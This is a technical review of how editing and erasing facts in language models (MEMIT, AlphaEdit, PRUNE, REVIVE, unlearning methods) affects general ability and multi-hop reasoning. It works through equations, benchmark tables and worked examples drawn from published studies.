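Editing many facts in a single update can harm a model even without a sequence of edits. Gu and colleagues used MEMIT and MEND to edit batches of facts at once in GPT2-XL and LLaMA-1, and scores on general tasks mostly fell as the batch grew. But a larger batch also changes more facts, so we can't tell from this result whether joint or sequential editing does less harm for the same number of facts.

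Lin and colleagues used MEMIT to edit the same total number of facts in Llama-2-7B in batches of different sizes, from 1 to 1,000 facts, and tested the model on CommonsenseQA. Larger batches did less damage but didn't prevent it. This is the most relevant comparison for general ability, but it uses only one benchmark.

Comparisons of editing success are less consistent. MEMIT did better with a single batch in *The Mirage of Model Editing* and with four smaller batches in tests by Yoon and colleagues, but they had tuned its settings at that smaller batch size. The best schedule also depends on the method. FT-M, a form of ordinary training, did best in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with one edit at a time.

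MEMIT's penalty may explain part of this pattern. MEMIT penalises the squared disturbance to ordinary text, measured from the weights at the start of the current update. Suppose one joint update would shift some ordinary output by 1, for a penalty of 1. A hundred successive updates could each shift it by 0.01 in the same direction, producing the same total shift, but their penalties of 0.0001 each would add up to only 0.01. A sequence of updates can therefore move much further from the original model than a joint update, because the penalty for each step is small.

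This could explain why Yoon and colleagues' four batches inserted more facts than one joint batch but also disturbed neighbouring facts more. With very small batches, later updates also overwrite earlier ones. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tracked 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, made in five batches of 20. The first batch initially had a high success rate, but it fell sharply as the other batches followed.

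An editor can remove the discount by also protecting the keys of all earlier edits, $K_p$. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write MEMIT's sequential update in this form:

$$\Delta = RK_e^T(KK^T + K_pK_p^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}$$

For a single matrix with fixed keys and target values, successive updates of this kind end at the same weights as one joint update, because each step adds terms to the same least-squares problem. In a real model, the keys and targets change between edits, because the editor computes each target on a model that earlier edits have altered, and changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above. Some of the damage from sequential editing must therefore come from computing new edits on an already damaged model.

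### The choice of layer

Editing the same hundred facts can also do very different amounts of damage depending on the layer. Lin and colleagues used ROME to edit one layer of Llama-2-7B at a time. Edits to layers 5, 10 and 15 severely lowered the model's CommonsenseQA score within 20 edits. After 100 edits to layer 20, it still scored 46.3%, compared with 49.6% before editing.

They also used another language model to measure the perplexity of the edited model's answers. High perplexity means the text barely resembles language.

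| Edited layer | After 1 edit | After 20 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 28.6 | No answers |
| 15 | 7.6 | 50.1 | 17,221 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 9,830 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 603 | 1,444 |

Models edited at layers 25 and 30 also kept high CommonsenseQA scores, even though they could no longer write a meaningful sentence. The test gave them eight worked examples and counted only the first token of the answer, so they could still pick the right letter. Of the six layers, layer 20 was the only one where the edited model kept both its score and its ability to write.

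A layer that tolerates editing is useful only if edits also work there. Yoon and colleagues got their best edits from layer 1 in both Llama-2 and Llama-3, so the layer where edits work best may not be the one where they do the least damage.

### Updates that grow out of proportion

Successive edits greatly increase the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) tracked matrix norms through 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. MEMIT raised the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original value and AlphaEdit doubled them, while those of the surrounding layers stayed the same. No edit lowered the norm. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same steady growth in GPT2-XL with four editing methods, along with falling scores on eight tasks.

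Growth and damage both increase with the number of edits, so their correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Two methods provide a better test by shrinking the update while keeping the edits.

Gu and colleagues designed RECT, which keeps the 40% of entries in an update that change most relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. It retained over 94% of the editing success and better preserved performance on most general tasks, though not sentiment analysis. They didn't establish whether it works for large numbers of edits, and in later tests on a reasoning model it collapsed by 100 edits.

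Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, looked at which directions grow. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of independent mappings:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and is a standard measure of how sensitive a matrix is to small changes.

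Ma and colleagues asked how far a key would have to move for an edited matrix to return its old value. They proved an upper limit on this movement that rises with the condition number. In Llama-2-7B, the condition number rose because edits increased the largest singular value and left the smallest almost unchanged. The largest singular value of the summed MEMIT updates was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200.

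A higher limit permits more damage but doesn't show that it occurred. The evidence from their repair method, PRUNE, is more direct. PRUNE leaves the original matrix alone and shrinks any singular value $\hat\sigma$ of the summed update that exceeds $\sigma_{max}$, the largest in the original matrix:

$$\bar\sigma = \sigma_{max} + \log_\alpha\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{max}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly PRUNE shrinks singular values above $\sigma_{max}$. If $\sigma_{max}$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 2, a value of 80 becomes 13, while a value of 8 stays the same. Ma and colleagues applied this step once, after all the edits. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B scored nearly zero on arithmetic, summarising, question answering and inference. With PRUNE, it stayed close to its original scores and also retained the edits better.

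They repeated the test with ROME, this time editing definitions of concepts.

| Edits to Llama-2-7B | New answers, ROME | New answers, with PRUNE | Reasoning, ROME | Reasoning, with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 20.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 46.2% | 12.3% | 90.8% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 35.8% | 0% | 72.9% |

The row for 50 edits is close to an ideal comparison because both versions learned about the same share of the new answers. Their reasoning scores still differed fourfold. These scores may be percentages of the model's original score, in which case the comparison still holds. They can't be ordinary accuracy on GSM8K, since unedited Llama-2-7B solved only 14.4% of those problems in an earlier study.

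Most of the harm, then, came from a few directions in the update that were larger than they needed to be to store the new facts. But PRUNE kept a model edited with MEND usable for only about 20 edits, up from about 10. Ma and colleagues studied only edits made one fact at a time, so their results don't show how much PRUNE would help with a large joint batch.

### Writing only where ordinary text is silent

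MEMIT balances new facts against ordinary text. AlphaEdit tries to avoid the compromise by changing the matrix only along input directions that ordinary text doesn't use. Fang and colleagues take the matrix $KK^T$, computed from Wikipedia text, and find the directions in which it is almost zero. With those directions as the columns of $\hat U$, they form the projection

$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying an update by $P$ removes everything outside those directions. If the sampled keys have no component along them, then $PK = 0$ and

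$$(W_0 + \Delta P)K = W_0K$$

The outputs for all the sampled text therefore stay exactly the same, however large the update is. AlphaEdit then fits the new facts, with penalties on the size of the change and on disturbance to earlier edits:

$$\min_\Delta\; \|(W+\Delta P)K_e-V_e\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The update that it adds to the weights is

$$\Delta P = RK_e^TP(K_pK_p^TP + K_eK_e^TP + I)^{-1}$$

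where $I$ is the identity matrix. Compared with MEMIT's sequential formula, the term for ordinary text has gone and the projection has taken its place.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and found that AlphaEdit changed more facts than MEMIT and did less harm. On zsRE, AlphaEdit produced 94% of the new answers, compared with 35% for MEMIT. On CounterFact, it left 68% of neighbouring facts intact, compared with 52% for MEMIT and 89% in the unedited model.

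The fall from 89% to 68% also shows the limits of the guarantee, which applies only to keys in the sample. A neighbouring fact's key may overlap with an edited fact's key in the directions AlphaEdit is free to change.

Even for the sampled text, the guarantee is only approximate. The values that should be zero rarely are, so Fang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 as zero. In the two-dimensional layer used earlier, $KK^T$ had entries of 100 and 1. Neither is zero, so an exact projection would block every edit. A cutoff of 2 would allow any edit in the second direction, even though ordinary text uses it a little. MEMIT would still penalize edits that disturb that text, but AlphaEdit would not.

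*BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact. Under AlphaEdit, the disturbance to outputs that were supposed to be protected grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. This helps explain why AlphaEdit can look harmless for hundreds or thousands of edits and then fail. Suresh and Hariharan also found losses beyond factual recall after large-scale editing. Scores fell on HellaSwag, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests.

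### Protecting the strongest directions of the weights

AlphaEdit uses a sample of text to identify what to protect. Zhang and colleagues instead look at the original weights, and argue that general ability depends mostly on the weights' strongest singular directions. They ran three tests on the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B.

They first rebuilt the matrices from only their strongest components. The smallest set of components whose singular values made up 5% of the total recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four language-understanding tasks. That is impressive for so small a part of each matrix, but most of these tasks have only two possible labels, so a model that still answers in the right format can get a fair share of the score by guessing.

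They then divided the components into ten groups, each accounting for a tenth of the sum of the singular values, and added random noise of equal overall size to each group in turn. Noise in the strongest two groups sharply lowered performance, while noise in the weakest three barely changed it. The strong groups contain fewer directions than the weak ones, so each direction in them received more noise, which may exaggerate the difference.

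Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. The model's scores held steady in the early rounds, but it deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, its strongest directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

The timing doesn't quite establish that rotation caused the collapse, because one of the two similarity measures dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The rotation could also appear because an update adds a new direction stronger than all the old ones, which would then rank first even if the old directions still worked. MEMIT's updates do grow very large. In one GPT-J layer, 10,000 edits raised the matrix norm from 106 to 20,947. The old abilities may therefore be overpowered by the new direction rather than erased, which would also explain why PRUNE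 can recover them by shrinking the update.

A filter called REVIVE provides stronger evidence, because it intervenes on the directions instead of just observing them. Before each update, Zhang and colleagues decompose the current matrix and collect the strongest $k$ input directions in $V_k$ and output directions in $U_k$. They protect enough directions to cover 10% of the singular-value total. REVIVE then removes any part of the update that reads from or writes to a protected direction:

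$$\Delta_{safe} = (I-U_kU_k^T)\,\Delta\,(I-V_kV_k^T)$$

If a matrix has two input and two output directions and the stronger of each is protected, only one of the update's four entries survives:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & d \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter works with any method that produces a weight update. Zhang and colleagues compared MEMIT with and without it after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made in rounds of 100.

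| Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, zsRE | 35.7% | 0.08% | 83.5% |
| New object preferred, CounterFact | 7.0% | 62.3% | 95.6% |
| Neighbouring facts intact, CounterFact | 89.7% | 48.1% | 62.2% |

Models edited with REVIVE kept on average 86.3% of their scores on six general tasks after the 10,000 edits. Scores under MEMIT without the filter had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits, and those under AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. The same number of edits did far less damage with REVIVE, and the edits were also more successful.

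Zhang and colleagues also ran 20,000 edits but report only editing success, fluency and consistency for that experiment. After editing with MEMIT and REVIVE, the model still gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 91.9% of cases. The evidence that general ability is preserved stops at 10,000 edits and comes from classification tasks and MMLU, not multi-step arithmetic.

### Which directions are fragile?

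Ren and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues, because they locate the fragile directions at the weak end of the spectrum. But they study activations, the vectors that pass through the model, while Zhang and colleagues study weights.

Ren and colleagues collect the activations for $n$ inputs at one layer and find the directions along which they vary. The typical size of the activations along direction $k$ is

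$$a_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is now a singular value of the activations. If an edit moves the activation by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{a_k}$$

Suppose activations typically measure 100 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and an edit moves both by 1. The relative change is 1% in the strong direction and 1,000% in the weak one. Real activations are far more uneven. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value was about 75 million times the smallest.

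This is nearly true by definition, and Ren and colleagues say that it concerns "relative fragility, not semantic importance". A huge relative change does no harm if later layers ignore that direction. To connect $R_k$ with behaviour, they correlated its typical value with editing scores over a sequence of edits. The correlation with the share of new answers was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit, they found no significant correlation with any of the four scores. The reported significance levels imply only nine measurements per method. Longer sequences also tend to raise $R_k$ and lower the scores, so a strong correlation would appear even without a causal link.

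Both accounts can be correct descriptions. Zhang and colleagues added noise of a fixed absolute size and measured how much performance fell, while Ren and colleagues divided each change by the usual signal in its direction. A strong direction in the weights may not be strong in the activations, because its strength there also depends on how often inputs use it. Ren and colleagues found that the strongest activation directions stayed fairly stable early in a sequence, which is compatible with the strongest weight directions rotating later.

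Ren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about what causes the collapse. Ren and colleagues suggest that distortion begins in weak directions and spreads through later layers until reasoning fails. If so, REVIVE might be expected to hasten the collapse, because it forces every edit into weak directions of the weights, but it delays the collapse by thousands of edits. This favours Zhang and colleagues' explanation, though not conclusively, because each layer's output is added to vectors from the rest of the model, so a weak weight direction can coincide with a strong activation. AlphaEdit is a less useful test because it avoids the inputs that ordinary text uses, so it can keep $c_k$ small for ordinary text whichever output directions it changes.

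### What gentler updates imply for separability

These results most support selective erasure, the weakest form of the separability hypothesis. PRUNE, AlphaEdit and REVIVE all changed at least as many answers as older methods did, with less damage, so changing thousands of answers doesn't have to ruin the model. The collapses under older methods are therefore poor evidence that facts and general ability are entangled.

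Some evidence also suggests that facts and general ability use separate directions. REVIVE can't change the output for a key that lies entirely along protected directions, so its high success rate means that most edited facts have keys that extend well outside them. But the separation is only partial. When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share from 10% to 30%, the proportion of CounterFact edits that survived rewording fell from 85% to 68%, while more neighbouring facts stayed intact. Even with 10% protected, neighbouring facts were damaged considerably. Facts may overlap more with one another in the weaker directions than they do with general ability in the strong ones.

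None of this shows where the original facts are stored. These methods write new answers, and REVIVE leaves in place whatever the protected directions contributed to the old answer. An erasure method with the same restriction could stop the model from stating a fact while much of it remained in the protected directions, and removing that part might damage the abilities the filter is meant to protect.

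Wang and colleagues washed the whole set of facts in one pass through the layers, instead of making thousands of successive updates. The results suggest that their models' losses may have been mild partly because a joint update changes the weights less. If so, the losses could have been mild even if facts and reasoning shared many of the same directions.

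## Can a model still reason when the reasoning needs an erased fact?

A model with erased facts can fail a reasoning question because it has lost a fact the question needs, or because it has become worse at combining facts.

To answer the question "What is the capital of the country where Pelé was born?", a model needs two facts: Pelé was born in Brazil, and the capital of Brazil is Brasília.

### The missing-premise test

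Supplying the erased birthplace in the prompt helps to distinguish a missing fact from a weakened ability to infer. If the model then does as well as it did before the erasure, it had lost only the fact. If it still fails, it may have lost some ability to infer, but testing it on a few easier prompts is needed first to rule out other causes.

| Prompt for the washed model | What it checks |
|---|---|
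| Pelé was born in the country of | Whether the birthplace is gone |
| The capital of Brazil is | Whether the other fact survived |
| The capital of the country where Pelé was born is | Whether the two-step answer is gone too |
| Pelé was born in Brazil. The country where Pelé was born is | Whether the model can use the supplied fact at all |
| Pelé was born in Brazil. The capital of the country where Pelé was born is | Whether it can combine the supplied fact with a stored one |

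If the model can name Brazil's capital and repeat the birthplace it was given for Pelé, but can't name the capital of Pelé's country, that would be good evidence of damaged inference. If it can't even repeat the birthplace, the washing has blocked this particular material, and the test provides little evidence about inference. Asking the same questions about a footballer whose facts weren't erased would show whether the damage is general.

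The model could answer the last prompt without reasoning if the word "Brazil" triggers "Brasília" by association. Adding a second footballer, born in Argentina, would require the model to pick the right country.

### What happens when the erased fact is in the prompt

The nearest published experiment is by Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and two models fine-tuned on the answers. They erased 5% of the material with six methods, then asked about the erased material with and without the relevant passage in the prompt. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

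The table covers the three methods that best balanced forgetting with preserving other abilities. NPO trains the model to make the old answers less likely, RMU scrambles the model's internal vectors on the unwanted material, and UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted answers.

| Model and method | No passage | Passage supplied | Passage supplied, after modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
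| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

After RMU, the models could answer almost no questions about the erased authors, even when the prompt contained the answer. Gemma produced repeated word fragments. Yet Gemma still scored 0.60 on material outside the erased set, higher than after NPO or UNDIAL, so the usual check on other abilities did not detect the problem.

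Most of these questions only required the model to restate the passage, so its failures aren't evidence that its reasoning was damaged. RMU had made the model break down whenever the erased material came up.

The modified training in the last column adds a penalty when the model's answers with the passage differ from those of the original model. Peng and colleagues applied this penalty to the erased questions paired with their passages. These prompts were much the same as those in the test, so the near-perfect scores are less surprising. But models trained with the penalty also did much better than those trained without it when the passage was noisy or partly contradicted. Forgetting got slightly worse in some cases. With NPO on Gemma, for example, the score without the passage rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

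Nobody seems to have published a two-step version of this test, or any version for MEMIT or LAW. I expect MEMIT to have some trouble with the test, because it ties its change to the subject's name, whatever text comes before. A prompt that supplies Pelé's birthplace still contains his name, so the edited layers would probably push the model to stop. LAW may inherit the problem.

### How a model combines two facts without writing them down

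A model asked for the capital of the country where Pelé was born can write out that he was born in Brazil and then recall Brazil's capital. If it has to answer at once, it must recall both facts within a single pass through its layers. Researchers call such questions multi-hop and call the unstated middle term, here Brazil, the bridge.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge inside six models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied an internal vector into a second prompt, where the model had to describe whatever the vector represented. If the model described John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge.

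In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, when the model answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, at the last token of the phrase that pointed to it ("Imagine" in the example). The final answer (Yoko Ono in the example) appeared at layer 13.5 on average, at the end of the prompt. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the two averages were 11.9 and 17.2. The method found the bridge in only 46% of cases, so these averages leave out many questions.

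Biran and colleagues suspected that models sometimes identify the bridge too late, after the layers that could look up the second fact. They tested this by copying vectors from later layers into earlier ones and letting the model continue. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is optimistic because it counts a question as fixed if any of the many layer pairs worked, but it does show that many of these models had the facts they needed.

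The order of the two lookups matters for erasure. In GPT-J, MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. If a model looks up Brazil's capital in later layers when Brazil is only the bridge, removing the capital from the early layers might block the direct answer but not the two-step one. This is more plausible because *Back Attention* (2025) cites several studies that found knowledge is also stored in upper attention and MLP layers.

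Models don't always resolve the steps of longer questions in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable in Llama-3-8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. They argue that early layers recall many likely answers at once and later attention layers select among them, so a model can sometimes reach the right answer without completing every step. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after experimenters removed the first fact.

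### Models often failed to combine facts before any erasure

Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model fails a multi-hop question despite answering every component question correctly. We can use their counts to calculate how often each model succeeded when it knew all the facts.

| Steps | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 27% | 41% |
| 4 | 19% | 41% |

Even before any facts were erased, GPT-J failed more than half of the two-step questions whose facts it knew. A test of whether it can still reason when a needed fact is erased would therefore have to use questions it answered correctly before the erasure.

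This weakness partly depends on how a model learned its facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-step questions. Adding two-step statements about some of the people to the training text raised the score on new two-step questions about those people to as much as 76%, while the score for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. The models seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people more than they learned a general skill of combining facts.

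Larger models are less limited. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) finds that fine-tuned models fail to combine two invented facts but can succeed when one of the facts is real. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions without writing out its reasoning. Such a model would suit the test much better than GPT-J.

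### Do inserted facts carry through to their consequences?

If an edit changes Pelé's birthplace to Portugal, the model should then give Lisbon as the capital of his birth country. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit spreads to related facts in this way. MQuAKE tests whether an edit changes the answers to multi-hop questions. The edits in both benchmarks insert facts and never delete them.

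In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran MEMIT on three models with MQuAKE questions. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) ran MEMIT on the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model edited with MEMIT | New facts recalled | Multi-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 21.5% |
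| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | 12.8% |

After the edits, the first three models could state the new facts but could hardly use them in multi-hop reasoning, where their score rose by only about one percentage point.

This could mean that MEMIT damaged the models' inference, but another result from Gao and colleagues suggests that a model can store a fact in a form that works for direct questions and is of little use for inference. They used the same procedure to train two more copies of Qwen3-32B on the new facts, one with direct questions about each fact and the other with questions that used the fact as an intermediate step. Both copies recalled almost every new fact. When they had to answer immediately, the copy trained on direct questions got 36% of the multi-hop questions right, and the other got 89%.

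After MEMIT inserted new facts into Qwen3-32B, the model's recall of them fell from 93% to 29% when it reasoned step by step before answering. Gao and colleagues found that written reasoning can expose the conflict between a false new fact and the model's existing knowledge. In one case, a model trained with their own method recalled an inserted marriage, labelled it "fictional" and reverted to its original answer. Washing could have the same problem, since a fact that a model no longer gives as an immediate answer might return once the model reasons in writing.

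Multi-hop scores also fall as the number of edits grows. Mao and colleagues found this on DeepSeek-R1 with four methods that put the new facts in the prompt.

| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 28.9% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| MeLLo | 47.8% | 45.2% | 38.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepEdit | 59.7% | 55.9% | 51.2% | 40.9% |
| PokeMQA | 70.1% | 62.9% | 55.2% | 46.0% |

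The decline probably occurs because the right fact becomes harder to find among thousands of others. Damage to the model can't explain it, since none of these methods changes the weights. A similar decline after thousands of weight edits therefore wouldn't by itself show that the edits had harmed reasoning.

### Tests that delete facts

Most deletion experiments test whether a model can still deduce the erased fact, not whether it can still do reasoning that needs that fact. Under the strict standard in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), a fact counts as erased only if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. Erasing the fact that Pelé was born in Brazil would not be enough if the model retained the facts that he was born in Três Corações and that Três Corações is in Brazil.

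Current methods often don't meet this standard. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), five erasure methods left answers to multi-hop questions easier to recover than answers to single-fact ones in most of the models tested. *Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes a filter outside the model that splits a multi-hop question into simpler ones and checks them against a list of erased facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts as well. They chose 100 target facts about Harry Potter characters. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from the fact that they have the same father. They erased the targets alone, the targets and every supporting fact they had found, or the targets and a small selection of supporting facts whose removal would break each chain of deductions leading to a target. They also tested reasoning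 with BBH. The table shows their results with NPO.

| Model and facts erased | Chains broken (0 to 1) | Neighbouring answers unchanged | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 0 | 100% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Targets only | 0.79 | 88.9% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| All supporting facts | 0.97 | 64.7% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Selected supporting facts | 0.93 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, none | 0 | 100% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
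| Targets only | 0.57 | 89.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| All supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Selected supporting facts | 0.70 | 90.0% | 74.2% | 71.2% |

The Qwen results are good evidence for selective erasure in a model that can reason. Removing all the supporting facts changed over a third of the answers about neighbouring facts but lowered the BBH score by only about two points. However, the set of targets was small, and Gemma lost nearly seven points when only the 100 targets were erased.

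Gemma's score of zero on BBH is hard to interpret. The model still scored 73% on MMLU, so it may have lost the ability to produce a usable answer on BBH rather than the ability to reason. Its perfect score for broken chains also means little, because a wrong answer about any supporting fact counts as a broken chain.

That score also measures only whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model would combine them. Many models fail to combine facts when they can't write out the steps. A model that reasons better could deduce more of what was erased, so meeting the strict standard requires removing more facts from it.

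### Should reasoning from recalled facts count?

One view is that erasing a fact should also remove the conclusions that depend on it. If a developer removes a person's home address, the model should also stop naming the railway station nearest that address. Counting this as lost reasoning would penalise a method for working properly. The LAW paper's definition of reasoning avoids this problem because it covers only tasks that need no prior domain knowledge.

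The opposing view is that most useful reasoning starts from recalled knowledge. For example, a doctor who reads a list of symptoms has to remember which diseases cause them. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about science benchmarks in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, where a question may require recalling a fact and then applying it over several steps. Excluding such questions makes it much easier to claim that reasoning is intact.

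I think the first view is right about questions that depend on an erased fact, but it doesn't justify leaving out all questions that depend on recall. Erasing Pelé's birthplace should stop the model from naming the capital of his birth country, but it shouldn't affect the same question about Maradona, whose birthplace wasn't erased. LAW left the great majority of each model's facts in place, so there were plenty of questions like the one about Maradona to ask.

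A fair test would use two-step questions that the model answered correctly before washing and whose component facts it still recalls afterwards. A clear drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had become worse at combining facts, because it would still recall the facts it needed. The LAW experiments did not include such a test.

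## Are facts and reasoning kept in different parts of ordinary models?

Experimenters can also test whether facts and reasoning are separable without targeting any fact, by removing part of an ordinary model and checking which abilities fail. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with openly available training data. After they removed some directions from three of its MLP layers, the model could recite very little of the text it had memorised word for word. It also lost some facts and a third of its score on arithmetic word problems, but its scores on logic puzzles barely changed.

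### Ranking directions by curvature

Merullo and colleagues rank directions by loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the average rise is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^TF\delta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, an average over many tokens:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p\,(\nabla \log p)^T\right]$$

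The gradient $\nabla \log p$ gives how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of a token. A direction is sharp if small steps along it change the model's predictions a lot on average, and flat if they hardly change them.

The edit removes memorised text by deleting directions that are flat in $F$, which averages over a dataset. Each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, so those directions are flat on average. Earlier research linked memorised examples to sharp curvature because it looked at one example at a time, and a tiny change to the weights can break an exact recitation.

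Suppose a dataset has 1,000 passages. One direction helps the model with all of them and has a curvature of 1 on each, so its average curvature is also 1. Another direction only helps the model recite a single passage. Its curvature is 100 on that passage and zero on the other 999, so its average is 0.1. The second direction therefore has 100 times the curvature of the first on that passage, but only a tenth as much when averaged over the dataset.

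$F$ is far too large to compute for a language model. For a matrix of 10 million weights, it would have 100 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues therefore use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^T], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^T]$$

The vector $a$ is the input to the weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. $A$ measures how strongly text activates each input direction, as $KK^T$ does in MEMIT. $G$ measures how much the model's predictions depend on each output direction, which MEMIT does not take into account. Merullo and colleagues estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens.

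The symbol $\otimes$ means that K-FAC pairs every input direction with every output direction. If $v_j$ is an input direction with strength $\mu_j$ in $A$, and $u_i$ is an output direction with strength $\lambda_i$ in $G$, the curvature of the pair is

$$\Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\mu_j$$

The weight matrix is a sum of such pairs, each with a coefficient $C_{ij} = u_i^TWv_j$. The edit keeps the sharpest pairs, a set $S$ whose curvatures add up to 60% of the total, and drops the rest:

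$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^T$$

With input strengths of 5 and 1 and output strengths of 10 and 1, the four input-output pairs have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first is already 76% of the total, so the edit would keep that pair and delete the other three.

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to the MLP input and gate matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2. They chose these layers after trying other layers and thresholds. MEMIT changes the MLP output matrix instead.

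### What the edited model could still do

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison because Merullo and colleagues ran it both with and without a source text. Editing the model lowered its score from 78.0% to 64.8% without a source text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The edited model could still use a fact given in the prompt, even though it had become worse at recalling it.

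Some of the logic results are weak evidence because OLMo-2 was already close to guessing on several of the puzzles in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It scored 54% at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, for example, so its score had little room to fall. The puzzles it could do are better evidence. Its score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, and its score on working out who is lying went from 82.4% to 82.8%. The first gain is about 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance, but neither result suggests damage.

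Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model's accuracy on the largest city of a country changed by a few points, while its accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate, and Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The averaging argument predicts this pattern. Many passages mention that Paris is in France, so the directions that store this fact are useful for more of the text than those that store facts about an obscure executive.

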